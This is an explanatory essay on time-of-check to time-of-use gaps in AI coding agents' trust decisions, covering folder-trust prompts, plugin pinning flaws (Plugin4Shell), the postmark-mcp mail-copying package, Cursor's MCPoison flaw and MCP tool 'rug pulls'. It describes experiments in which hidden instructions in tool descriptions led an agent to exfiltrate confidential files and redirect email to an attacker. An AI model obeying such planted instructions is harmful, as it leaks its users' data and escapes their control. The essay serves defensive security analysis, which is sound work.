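# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in the trust decisions of AI agents

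## Checks, uses and the time between them

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between when a computer system checks that something is acceptable and when it acts on the result. If the thing can change in between, the result may no longer hold. Operating-system engineers have known about the problem since the 1970s, and it has reappeared in AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account.

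Suppose a programmer opens a project folder with a coding agent on Monday, and the agent asks whether she trusts the folder. She looks through the files, finds nothing odd and answers yes, and the agent stores her answer. On Wednesday she downloads her colleagues' latest changes, which include a new script that the agent runs whenever it starts. The agent looks up the folder and finds her answer, which was a good one for the folder as it was on Monday, and runs the script even though she has never seen it.

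### The Unix file race

The textbook case comes from Unix, the operating system whose design Linux and macOS follow. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's full powers even when an ordinary user starts them, because part of their job needs those powers. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that belongs to the user. It should write only where the user could have written unaided, but the operating system will not hold it to that, since an administrator may write anywhere. So the program polices itself:

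1. It hands the system a path (the file's address in the tree of folders) and asks whether this user may write to the file there.
2. If the answer is yes, it opens the file at the same path and writes.

Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file. Both steps work correctly, but the write goes to the password file instead of the harmless file that was checked.

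*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) treats this as the archetype of a family of flaws and reports that several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, suffered from it. The paper explains the flaw by distinguishing a file's name from the file itself. A path is a name that works as a set of directions. The system follows these directions folder by folder each time a program uses the path, so two operations on the same path can reach different files if somebody alters a folder in between. Unix also lets a program refer to a file by a file descriptor, which the system issues when the program opens the file. Every operation through that descriptor reaches the same file, whatever happens to its name.

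Bishop and Dilger call the mistake a binding flaw, in which the programmer wrongly assumes that an identifier stays bound to its object. "Binding" can also describe what a recorded decision is tied to, such as a name, a path, a version number or the exact contents of a file.

Two things have to be true before anyone can exploit such a flaw. The program must leave an interval between an operation that creates an assumption and a later one that depends on it (the "programming condition"), and somebody untrusted must be able to upset the assumption during that interval (the "environmental condition"). The same program can therefore be safe when it works in a folder that only the administrator can alter, and unsafe in a shared folder for temporary files. Bishop and Dilger write w(I, o) for the proposition that an untrusted user can alter the object o, or what its name leads to, during the interval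 I. For a file f at the end of a chain of folders d₁ to dₙ they prove that

w(I, d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One weak folder anywhere along the path is enough.

They also note that a file's current contents don't matter when a program is about to overwrite it, but when a program is about to read it, an attacker can leave the name alone and edit the contents. This matters more for agents than for the programs in their study, because agents read a lot, including settings, scripts and tool descriptions. A file descriptor doesn't prevent this attack, because it still refers to the same file after someone changes the contents.

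In 1996, Bishop and Dilger traced the idea back to two studies of operating-system security, published in 1976 and 1978, which classed the flaw among errors of timing and synchronisation. The flaw violates the principle of complete mediation, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority," which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They warned that designers would want to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and that such proposals deserve scepticism because the system must update every remembered result whenever authority changes.

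Monday's stored yes is a remembered result of this kind, but Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about changes of authority, as when an owner withdraws a user's permission while the user still has the file open. (They saw no comfortable way to handle this, since letting the user finish may expose sensitive data and cutting the user off at once disrupts the work in progress.) In the example, the folder changed and the programmer withdrew nothing. Agents encounter both kinds of change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its only approval for it. The release has not changed, so it passes a version check, and the agent publishes it although nobody now permits it.

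### The condition in symbols

A formal version of all this comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*. They wrote it for agents that operate web browsers, but little in it is specific to browsers. Let t_c be the time of check and t_u the time of use. The window is the interval [t_c, t_u), and s_c and s_u are the states of the environment at its two ends. Let a be the action that the agent settled on at the time of check, and let Bind(a, s) be the concrete thing that a refers to when the environment is in state s: this button, that price, this file. A vulnerability exists when

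s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words, the state changed between check and use, so the same action now refers to a different target. The second half implies the first, since Bind depends only on the action and the state, but stating both makes it clear that change alone is harmless. For example, if a clock on a web page advances while the agent is thinking, the state changes but the action still refers to the same target.

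In the Unix case, a is "write to the file at this path". Bind gives the user's own file at the check and the password file at the use, so the condition holds. In the case of the Monday folder, a is "run the folder's start-up script", and the result depends on what Bind returns. If it returns a location, the location is the same on both days and the condition does not hold. If it returns the script's contents, the two sides differ and the condition holds. Jiang and colleagues define the target as an element or a value, which allows Bind to return contents. Contents are surely what matter for anything an agent reads or runs, so designers who store trust by location are in effect using the wrong Bind.

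The condition can also be met without an attacker, for example when an advertisement loads late and moves to the spot the agent is about to click.

Jiang and colleagues identify the root cause as the lack of an atomic operation, one that checks and acts in a single step so that nothing can happen in between. Operating systems have gained some atomic operations for files, but web pages have none. A page keeps running its scripts and timers while the agent decides what to do, and outside programs have no standard way to freeze it.

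### Three failures that look alike

Three things can go wrong between a trust decision and the action that relies on it. Distinguishing them matters because a fix for one may not fix another.

The thing checked may change after the check, which is TOCTOU in the standard sense. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes a product that checks a resource before using it, where the resource can change in between "in a way that invalidates the results of the check".

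A trust decision may also rest on a name instead of the contents. MITRE's *CWE-386* describes software that relies on a fixed name even though the name can lead to different objects over time, and the catalogue lists this as a peer of TOCTOU. The Monday folder has both problems, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur alone. If the programmer deletes her project and downloads a stranger's into a folder with the same name, the project she approved no longer exists, but a program that recorded only the path will still trust the folder. Another program might record a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents), compare it once at the start of a session, and then read the file again an hour later without comparing. If the file has changed since the check, the program will act on the new contents even though its record was precise.

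Finally, the use may come before the check. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, reported a flaw of this type in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran code before the user had clicked "trust". This is an ordering error and not a race in the strict sense, because the fault occurs on every run, whatever the timing and without anyone changing anything. In the notation above, t_u comes before t_c, so there is no window. MITRE has a separate class, *Incorrect Behavior Order*, for products that do related things in the wrong sequence. The case still belongs with the other two because in all three the user sees a prompt that appears to govern what the agent does, while the agent acts on something no valid decision covers. The same parts of the product are usually involved too, the trust prompt and whatever code runs at start-up. Anyone moving a check closer to its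 use also has to get the order right first.

Some evidence suggests that the distinctions matter in practice. Santos-Grueiro reviewed seventeen fixed security advisories from three agent products, all concerning approvals that failed. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do. A tool that watched for changes would have caught none of these twelve, however promptly it detected changes. Three products are too few to estimate how common each fault is among agents generally.

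Three terms for remedies follow from these distinctions. Pinning means recording a version or a hash and accepting only what matches it, which addresses the weakness of names. Trust on first use is a looser rule that means accepting whatever arrives first and objecting only if something different arrives later. Re-verification means repeating a check at or near the time of use. Unix engineers tried this against file races, with mixed results.

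### Where an agent's user grants trust

An agent takes in material from many places, and its user or host accepts that material at different times. Some of it arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a standard for how agents discover and call external tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, and it may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. The server defines each tool with a name, a description and an input format. The model reads this definition to decide when and how to call the tool, so the wording can influence what the agent does. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server's operator waits for a tool to be approved and then changes it to do harm.

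Other material runs without the model choosing it. A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set point. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists hooks that run at the start and end of a session, on each turn of the conversation, and before and after each tool call. Hooks can come from the user's own settings, a plugin, or the project folder. Opening an unfamiliar folder is risky because it may contain hooks that the agent will run before the model has read anything.

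The folder-trust prompt is meant to keep potentially harmful features off until the user decides whether to trust a folder. Microsoft (2021) explained this design when it introduced Workspace Trust in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, which opens new folders in a Restricted Mode. The developers first tried a passive notification, delayed for as long as possible, but settled on a large dialog box that interrupts the user for every new folder, and users complained about it. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* documentation, Restricted Mode now disables or limits AI agents, along with the terminal, automated tasks and extensions. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises people to review a project's tasks, hooks and MCP server commands before they trust it. This is sound advice, but the review covers only what the project contains at that time.

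Coding agents have adopted the trust prompt, and they usually save the answer. IBM's agent Bob asks when a user first opens a folder, before it loads any of the project's configuration. According to IBM's *Workspace trust* page, Bob saves the choice and does not ask again for that folder. The user can also trust the parent folder, which covers every folder inside it. The code editor Zed keeps trust choices across restarts and stores them by folder path and remote connection. Claude Code shows its trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they have not yet trusted, and MCP servers that come with a project need separate approval. In the user's home directory, however, Anthropic's documentation says that acceptance lasts only for the current session. It also says that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively. Engineers use this headless mode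 in automated build systems, where nobody is present to answer.

An agent with persistent memory stores notes in one session and reads them in later ones. The check, if there is one, happens when the agent writes the note. By the time the agent reads the note in a later session, the web page or document it was based on may have long been out of view.

Put in the order in which a user meets them, the moments run roughly as follows.

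| Moment | What the user or host accepts | When the agent relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a plugin or extension | The package as it is that day | In every later session, updates included |
| Opening a project | The folder, at the folder-trust prompt | In every later session in that folder |
| Connecting an MCP server | The server and its tool definitions | At each call to one of its tools |
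| Approving a single action | The command, file or page then in view | Seconds or minutes later, when the action runs |
| Saving to persistent memory | A note the agent has written | In any later session that reads the note |

### From milliseconds to months

In the Unix race, the check and the use are a few lines apart in the same program, and the gap between them typically lasts milliseconds or less. An attacker generally needs an account on the same machine and has to act within that gap, often after many failed attempts.

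An agent is far slower because a language model has to read the result of each step and work out what to do next, which Jiang and colleagues say can take seconds and sometimes longer. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) timed the interval between pairs of tool calls in which the second relied on what the first had read. The interval averaged 1.7 seconds in a simulated workplace chat system. Newer models may be quicker or may deliberate for longer, but the delay comes from using a model to choose each step.

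Storing a trust decision makes the gap much longer. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes an open-source maintainer who starts using a coding agent and trusts the project folder because all the code in it is the maintainer's own. Some months later the project has become popular, and strangers are submitting changes for review. In Bishop and Dilger's terms, the environmental condition was false when the maintainer made the decision but has since become true. Only the maintainer could alter the folder's contents then, but now anyone with an account on the hosting site can. With a gap this long, an attacker doesn't have to win a race and can submit a change through the ordinary channels at any time.

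Long windows are probably easier to spot than short ones when the decision is stored, but this is less clear for gaps inside a single task. Bishop and Dilger built a scanner that searched a program's source code for pairs of operations that might form a check and a use. It flagged 24 candidates in a version of the mail program sendmail, and inspection showed that five were real. They also showed that no scanner can get every program right. Agents are harder to scan because the sequence of operations is not in the source code, but is generated by the model for each request. Lilienthal and Hong therefore argue that the classic defences, which assume fixed code and a well-defined path through it, cannot be applied to agents unchanged. There is little research on the agent version so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* puts only two papers in its TOCTOU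 category, Lilienthal and Hong's and a later one on browser agents.

Long windows bring a second difficulty, which hardly arises in the Unix case: the changes made during them may be legitimate. When a user's file turns into the password file between two lines of code, something is always wrong, and the program can stop without annoying anyone. But a project folder is there for people to change. If the agent in the example asked again after every change, the programmer would be answering prompts all day and would soon answer them without looking. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for psychological acceptability, meaning that a protection mechanism has to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. Complete mediation takes little effort when the operating system does the checking, but it conflicts with psychological acceptability when a person has to do it.

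## Trust granted at install: plugins, packages and extensions

A plugin is a bundle of additions to an agent. In Claude Code, it can contain hooks, MCP servers and skills (written instructions that the model reads when a task calls for them). A plugin normally has the same access as the agent, which has the same access as the person running it, so a malicious plugin faces no further barrier once someone installs it.

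Most plugins come from a marketplace, a file that lists plugins and gives an address for each. According to Anthropic, Claude Code fetches a remotely hosted plugin from that address when the user installs it. The marketplace and the plugin's repository (the online store that holds its code and history) can therefore have different owners, and a careful, honest marketplace owner may list a plugin whose repository owner is careless and dishonest.

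### What the user and the marketplace check

Before installing a plugin, a Claude Code user sees a page that describes it and can list the commands, skills, hooks and servers it will add, according to Anthropic. For a plugin from a custom marketplace, the page may show only a note that Claude Code will discover the components during installation, in which case the user agrees before seeing the list. The user also chooses a scope, and the broadest one turns the plugin on in every project on the machine, including future ones. If the plugin depends on others, Claude Code installs those too and names them afterwards.

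A user can see from all this what kinds of thing a plugin contains. Few people will read the code, so in practice they rely on the marketplace to have checked it. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens plugins before they enter its community marketplace, and the catalogue pins each one to a particular commit.

A commit is a snapshot of a project's files. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, identifies each commit by a 40-character hash. A catalogue can point to a plugin by this hash or by a branch or version tag, but the repository's owner can move a branch or tag to different code at any time. GitHub recommends the hash in its reference for Copilot's command-line agent, and says installs pinned this way are immune to such moves.

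A version number is a much weaker binding than a hash, because the author chooses it. Anthropic says that if a plugin in a Claude Code marketplace sets a version number, users receive an update only when that number changes. The author can still deliver any code by changing the number.

The author's identity is harder to establish than either. Several agents, including Codex, Copilot and Cursor, now accept a shared plugin format called Agent Plugins 1.0, in which the author's name is an optional field that the author fills in. *Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026), a guide to the format, notes that the format has no way to verify that a plugin comes from its claimed author.

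### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody enforced

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at AIR, a company that sells security tools for agent add-ons, reported that four coding agents did not enforce their plugin pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit when it installed a plugin, but none checked that the files it received belonged to that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code. The agent would still report a clean install at the pinned commit, according to Constantin's (2026) news report on the findings, also titled *Plugin4Shell*.

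The time of check here is when a reviewer reads the commit and the marketplace records its hash, and the time of use is every later install or update. The agents had the recorded hash but did not enforce it. The hash already identified the reviewed commit exactly, so a more precise record would not have helped.

The reviewers could not repair the fault themselves. According to AIR, a marketplace cannot fully close the gap because the agent turns the pin into files on the user's own machine. Constantin describes the fix in the agent as one added line. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if that differs from the pin.

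Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September. The position then was as follows.

| Agent | First fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No public sign of a fix by 27 September |
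| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it is retiring the product and will not patch it |

OpenAI mentioned its fix in its list of changes, in an entry about verifying plugin checkouts. Digital Matters found nothing about pins in Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179, which have nine entries on matters such as dropped connections and scrolling. An administrator who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install 2.1.179 quickly.

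AIR rates the flaw as high severity and calls it zero-click remote code execution (an attacker can run code on someone's machine without that person doing anything). No one else has publicly disputed or confirmed the rating. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE identifier (the number the security industry uses to track a known flaw), and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters takes both facts from The Hacker News, and its own search also found no advisory.

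How serious the flaw was for a given user depended partly on how easily an attacker could get control of a plugin's repository, whether by being its author, stealing a maintainer's account or taking over a repository that had changed hands. In earlier research, AIR counted 925 skills, in use by 134,000 agents, that had been hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, which suggests that the risk is realistic.

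The other is whether the agent updates its plugins automatically, because otherwise the victim has to install or update something. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, says that Claude Code and Codex both do so by default. For Claude Code this is too broad, at least under the current defaults. Anthropic's documentation says that automatic updates are on for most of its official marketplaces and off for its community marketplace and third-party ones. "Zero-click" therefore fits plugins from most official marketplaces, but users of community or third-party plugins would have had to turn on automatic updates or request an update.

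AIR also has a commercial interest here, since its report says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected. The "millions of agents" in the report's title were exposed, not necessarily attacked. But the basic finding looks solid, because OpenAI's own change list describes the missing check.

### postmark-mcp: an update that nobody reviewed

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. It may be the first such flaw in the agents themselves, but a year earlier someone had reached agents' users by the same route without exploiting a flaw.

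In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. The package was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. According to Koi, the first fifteen versions did only that. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News dated to 17 September 2025, still sent email as usual, so users had nothing to notice, but it also sent a hidden copy of every message to an address that the package's author controlled.

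This is a simple example of a rug pull. A programmer who had read version 1.0.15 line by line and judged it harmless would have been right, but that judgement applied only to that version. Any machine set to fetch the newest release then ran 1.0.16 based on trust in 1.0.15. Pinning the earlier version would have kept the harmful one out.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi started from about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth represented active use, and estimated that roughly 300 organisations were affected. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 copied messages daily. Both assumptions are guesses. Automated systems and repeat installs also inflate download counts, and downloading an earlier version did no harm unless the user later updated. The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, so 300 affected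 organisations is unlikely unless a large share of those downloads came from separate, active users. Koi's figure is best read as a rough upper estimate.

Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. So the name was misleading from the first version, and anyone who checked the publisher with Postmark could have rejected the package before the harmful code existed. The package's later removal from npm stopped new installs, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail until their owners deleted them.

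The change to postmark-mcp had to arrive as a new version, which a pin could have blocked and a reviewer could have compared with the last one. But some plugins contain only the address of a server that somebody else runs. Red Hat (2026) warns that the server's operator can change what it returns without any commit or review, so even a properly enforced pin on the plugin does not cover those changes.

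### An impostor has no window

In late October 2026, the marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reportedly carried a fake Claude Code extension that contained harmful code. Like postmark-mcp, it borrowed a known name. But if the extension was harmful from its first release, it is not a TOCTOU case, because the error was in the check itself and the code did not change after the user accepted it.

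Which remedies work depends on this difference. Repeating the check would not have caught the impostor, which always matched what the user had installed. Pinning it would have made things worse by keeping the harmful version in place. For postmark-mcp, pinning was the right defence, and reading the early versions carefully did not help. With Plugin4Shell, the marketplace had reviewed and pinned the code, but users were still exposed until the agent compared the files with the pin.

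Knowing who published a plugin, package or extension helps protect against impostors, and marketplaces help a little with this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses to add a marketplace that uses one of the exact names reserved for Anthropic's official marketplaces. This makes it harder to pass off a whole catalogue as Anthropic's, but it does not establish who wrote an individual plugin in another catalogue.

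### Automatic updates

When an agent updates a plugin automatically, it treats the user's decision about one version as a decision about the publisher. Someone who installs a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace probably does trust Anthropic more than any particular set of files, and would want the next version as well. Someone who installs a small tool by an unknown author after looking through its code is less likely to have meant to trust the author's later versions.

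The defaults roughly follow this distinction. Claude Code's automatic updates are on mainly for the official marketplaces, as described above. Copilot's command-line agent updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder, and users can turn on the same updates for marketplaces they have added. GitHub also says that a project cannot turn these updates on through its own settings file, because the agent accepts the setting but ignores it. This is a sensible precaution, since opening someone else's project could otherwise change how the user's plugins update.

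Claude Code downloads plugin updates after a session has started, but the running session keeps the versions it has already loaded. The user sees a notice naming the updated plugin, and the next session loads the new version automatically. Anthropic describes this notice in less detail than the install page, which can list every hook and server. A user who wants to know whether a plugin has gained a hook since they approved it has to check. Claude Code is stricter with plugins that install by running a command on the user's machine. It shows the command and asks the user to accept it first, and a bulk update of the marketplace skips these plugins, so the user has to update them one at a time.

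The history of Plugin4Shell is a good argument against turning automatic updates off, even after postmark-mcp. Anthropic released its fix on 16 June, and AIR published the flaw on 17 September. Anyone whose copy of Claude Code updated itself was protected for three months before the details became public. An organisation that had frozen the program at an older version, perhaps out of caution, was still vulnerable on the day of publication, and the release notes would not have alerted it. Those updates were to the agent and not to a plugin, but plugin authors also find and fix mistakes.

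The approval of a frozen version can become outdated when knowledge about that version changes, for instance when someone discovers a serious vulnerability in it. The hash still matches, because a hash can only show that the contents are the same as before. Santos-Grueiro's example of the release that had lost its approval is similar.

One compromise is for the marketplace to review each new commit, move the pin once the commit passes, and let agents install the pinned version. Users then get security fixes without accepting unreviewed code, but they have to wait for each fix during review, which matters if attackers already know about the vulnerability. The review also has to catch a small malicious addition to a tool that otherwise works. Automated screening would probably not have reliably caught the one in postmark-mcp, because mail programs ordinarily send copies of emails.

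## Tool servers that change after approval

An agent learns which MCP servers to use from the user's settings, a plugin or a file in the project folder. Each server's entry there contains the command that starts it, if it runs on the user's machine, or its address, if it is remote. Some agents ask the user to approve a new server once and may then use it for months.

During those months, somebody can edit the entry, or the server's operator can change the tools while the entry stays the same. In 2025, security researchers documented the first possibility as a flaw in a particular product and the second as a weakness of MCP in general.

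### MCPoison: an approval attached to a name

The product was Cursor. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that the editor remembered a user's approval of an MCP server by the entry's name alone. The three work for the security company Check Point, which calls the flaw MCPoison. An attack would go like this:

1. Several programmers share a project that includes a file listing MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command and sometimes arguments (further details for the command).
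2. One of them opens the project in Cursor, which asks her to approve an entry it has not met before. The command is harmless, so she says yes, and Cursor records her approval under the entry's name.
3. Somebody with write access to the project later replaces the command and keeps the name.
4. She downloads the latest changes or reopens the project. Cursor finds her approval under the name and runs the new command without asking.

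Cursor processed the file every time she opened the project, so the new command would run each time. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the action is "start the server with this name", and Bind should return the command. The command changed between check and use, but Cursor compared only the name, which stayed the same.

The attacker needed permission to write to a branch the victim was using, or some way to write files on the victim's machine, according to MITRE's public record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) attributes that wording to Cursor's own advisory. The most likely attacker was therefore a colleague, or someone who had taken over a colleague's account. The severity score of 7.2 out of 10 reflects this by rating the privileges an attacker needs as high.

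A person with write access can already slip harmful code into the program that everyone on the team builds and runs, but colleagues would have to build and run it. Here, they only had to open the project. Cursor's prompt also gave people reason to expect a choice before a project's server entry ran anything on their machine.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. MITRE published the vulnerability record on 1 August, and Check Point published its report on 5 August. The release notes for 1.3, much like Anthropic's notes for its Plugin4Shell fix a year later, did not mention the vulnerability, so Check Point tested the new version. It found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a prompt, and the changed entry takes effect only if the user approves it.

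Cursor asks for approval even when an edit only adds a space, so it doesn't have to judge which edits are harmless, which an attacker could try to exploit. The entries are only a few lines long and probably change rarely, so there should be few extra prompts. The fix doesn't cover changes to the server itself, because an entry only describes how to start it. The server is a separate program that can turn harmful in an update, as postmark-mcp did.

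There is no sign that anyone used MCPoison in an attack before the fix. Tenable, another security company, says attackers did not exploit it as a zero-day (before the vendor knew of it). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also noted no exploitation, but it did so on 4 August 2025, the day before Check Point published its report. CISA's note therefore does not cover attacks by anyone who learned of the flaw from the report and targeted users who had not updated.

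MITRE's record classifies the flaw as command injection, which covers programs that fail to clean up untrusted text before running it as a command. Anyone counting TOCTOU flaws in agents by searching for the TOCTOU class would therefore miss this one, although it is among the clearest examples.

### How a tool definition reaches the model

MCPoison at least left a trace, because the edited file was part of the project and its history would show who had changed it. With a remote server, nothing on the user's side needs to change at all. To see why, it helps to follow how an agent finds out about tools. The part of the agent that communicates with MCP servers is called the client, and the exchange, as set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), runs as follows:

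1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool. Besides the name, description and input format, this can include a display title, an output format and annotations (notes on how the tool behaves).
3. The client puts the definitions into the model's context, which is the text the model works from.
4. When a task seems to need a tool, the model picks one and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call to the server, and the result goes into the context too.

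The model needs the tool definitions in its context before it can choose which tool to call, and they stay there while it does the rest of its work. A sentence in one tool's description can therefore affect how the model uses another tool, even if the model never calls the first one.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) points out that clients often show users a simplified version of a tool's description while the model gets the full text. A user who approves a tool from its name and a one-line summary has not checked the full description, which is the part that matters most.

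### The remote rug pull

Invariant Labs, an agent security research company, published that notification on 1 April 2025. The rug pull it describes exploits clients that ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. The operator of a malicious server can first supply an innocent tool description, then later replace it with one that contains instructions for the model. The client fetches the new description and passes it to the model, and the user's approval still stands.

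Invariant compared this to attacks on package indexes such as PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where a harmless package can later become harmful. The comparison fits a server installed as a package, such as postmark-mcp. It fits a remote server less well, because a remote tool's definition exists only as a reply to a request, so there is no earlier version to compare it with unless somebody saved that reply.

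The company also ran two experiments on Cursor. Both used a tool whose description was malicious from the start, so neither tested whether a client notices a change. In one, a tool that supposedly added two numbers had hidden instructions in its description, and the agent read confidential files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation prompt hid most of what the agent was about to send.

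In the other experiment, Invariant also connected the agent to a trustworthy email server. The malicious tool's description made the agent use the email tool to send messages to the attacker, even though the user had named a different recipient. A prompt before each use of the malicious tool would not have helped, because the agent called only the email tool, which the user had good reason to trust. Invariant noted that after a rug pull, a server could influence an agent this way without ever appearing in the log of the agent's actions.

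### Announced and silent changes

A server's operator can change its tools openly, and MCP has a notice for such changes. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 changed the rules for these notices. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) described that revision in September, when it was still the latest. A client that wants notices now has to open a subscription and list the kinds it wants. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server must not send any others. If the server has declared that it supports notices about tools, it "should" send one to subscribers when the list changes, which in a technical standard is a strong recommendation, not an obligation. The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again to see what changed.

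The absence of a change notice is weak evidence that a server's tools are unchanged. The client may not have subscribed, the connection may have dropped, or the server may not support notices. A malicious operator would have no reason to send one.

The July revision added a second mechanism, a time in milliseconds for which the client may treat a list as fresh. McCaffrey (2026) proposed it in *SEP-2549* because many clients and servers struggle to keep open the long-lived connections that notices need. Once the time runs out, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. The time is only a hint, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that the server may change its tools sooner.

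McCaffrey considered a malicious server, but only one that sets a very long cache time so that clients keep an outdated list, and judged the risk minimal. In a rug pull, the danger is a fresh list, which may contain new definitions that nobody has approved, whereas an outdated list still contains the ones the user approved. The caching rules ensure that the client has a recent list, but not that the user has approved it.

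Caching hints give clients many opportunities to check for changed definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the guide to this feature in the official Python toolkit, servers built with the toolkit mark every list as immediately stale unless the developer chooses otherwise. A client that follows the hint may fetch the list every time it is needed. If the client has kept a copy of the approved definitions, it could compare the new ones against them each time with almost no extra work.

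Many changes will be harmless. In a thread on Cursor's user forum, *MCP*, users reported that Cursor's command-line agent ignored change notices during a session, and they wanted the agent to act on those notices. One user described servers that start with a single tool and add others once the user opts in, servers that offer more tools after a login, and servers that adapt their tools to the type of project. An agent that asked for approval after every change would interrupt people in all of these cases.

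Under the July revision, a server's tool list may no longer differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests, though it may still depend on the user's permissions. This seems to rule out the server that adds tools after an opt-in call, while still allowing different lists before and after a login. If honest servers follow the rule, a list that changes during a task will be more unusual and more worth asking about.

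### What the specification requires of clients

The Model Context Protocol specification does not require a client to compare a tool's definition with the one the user approved, or to ask again when they differ. The official draft of the next revision lists security measures that clients should take: ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before calling a tool, check results before the model gets them, set time limits, keep logs, and follow some technical rules about input formats. None of these measures deals with a tool that has changed since its approval. The list of changes in the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), does not add such a requirement either.

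The one firm rule about what servers write in their definitions is that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That exception leaves clients exposed to a rug pull, because the user has already decided to trust the malicious server. The exception ties trust to the server's identity, which has not changed.

The Model Context Protocol's general principles might go further if read strictly. Under them, the host (the application that contains the client) must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. A user who understood a tool's old definition has arguably not consented to its new one. But the consent principle applies when the agent invokes a tool, and by then the model has already read the definition. In Invariant's email experiment, the agent could do harm without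 invoking the malicious tool.

The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions from MCP. In earlier revisions, the client and server began with a handshake, which was a natural time to check what the server offered. Each request is now independent. A client can still check the tools whenever the user starts a new conversation, but its developers have to decide when a conversation starts, because the protocol no longer defines a starting point.

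### Definition, code and data

So far "the tool" has mostly meant its definition, but a tool can also change in two other ways.

| What changes | Example | What the client can see |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | The description gains instructions for the model | The new text, once the client fetches the list again |
| The code behind the tool | An email tool starts keeping a copy of each message | Nothing, if the server is remote |
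| The data the tool returns | A forecast changes, or a web page has new contents | Each result, when it arrives |

A client can detect any change to a tool's definition by comparing hashes. This doesn't work for the data the tool returns, because that data is supposed to change, as a weather tool's forecasts do.

A client cannot inspect the code of a remote server. A change to that code may show up in the results, for instance if a tool begins to return wrong values, but an email tool that starts secretly keeping copies can return the same confirmation as before. The change may also be outside the server's own code. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, lists servers whose dependencies (the third-party software they use) become malicious and servers whose address starts leading to a different machine.

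Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how often results change when the definition and version number do not. They took 59 tools from 16 published servers, fixed each server at one version and recorded the replies to a set of test requests. Over the next eleven weeks they sent the same requests eleven more times. Seven tools gave replies that differed by more than their normal variation:

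- Three were weather tools, whose content had changed for legitimate reasons.
- One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. On a scale where 0 means no difference from the original replies and 1 is the maximum, it started at 0.10 and reached 1.00 by day 55.
- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. The servers accepted a wide range of versions of a library for checking inputs, and a newer one worded its error messages differently.

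Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of this. Sixteen servers are a small sample, but the reinstalled tools are a useful example because anyone who checked only the server's version number would have concluded that the software was identical.

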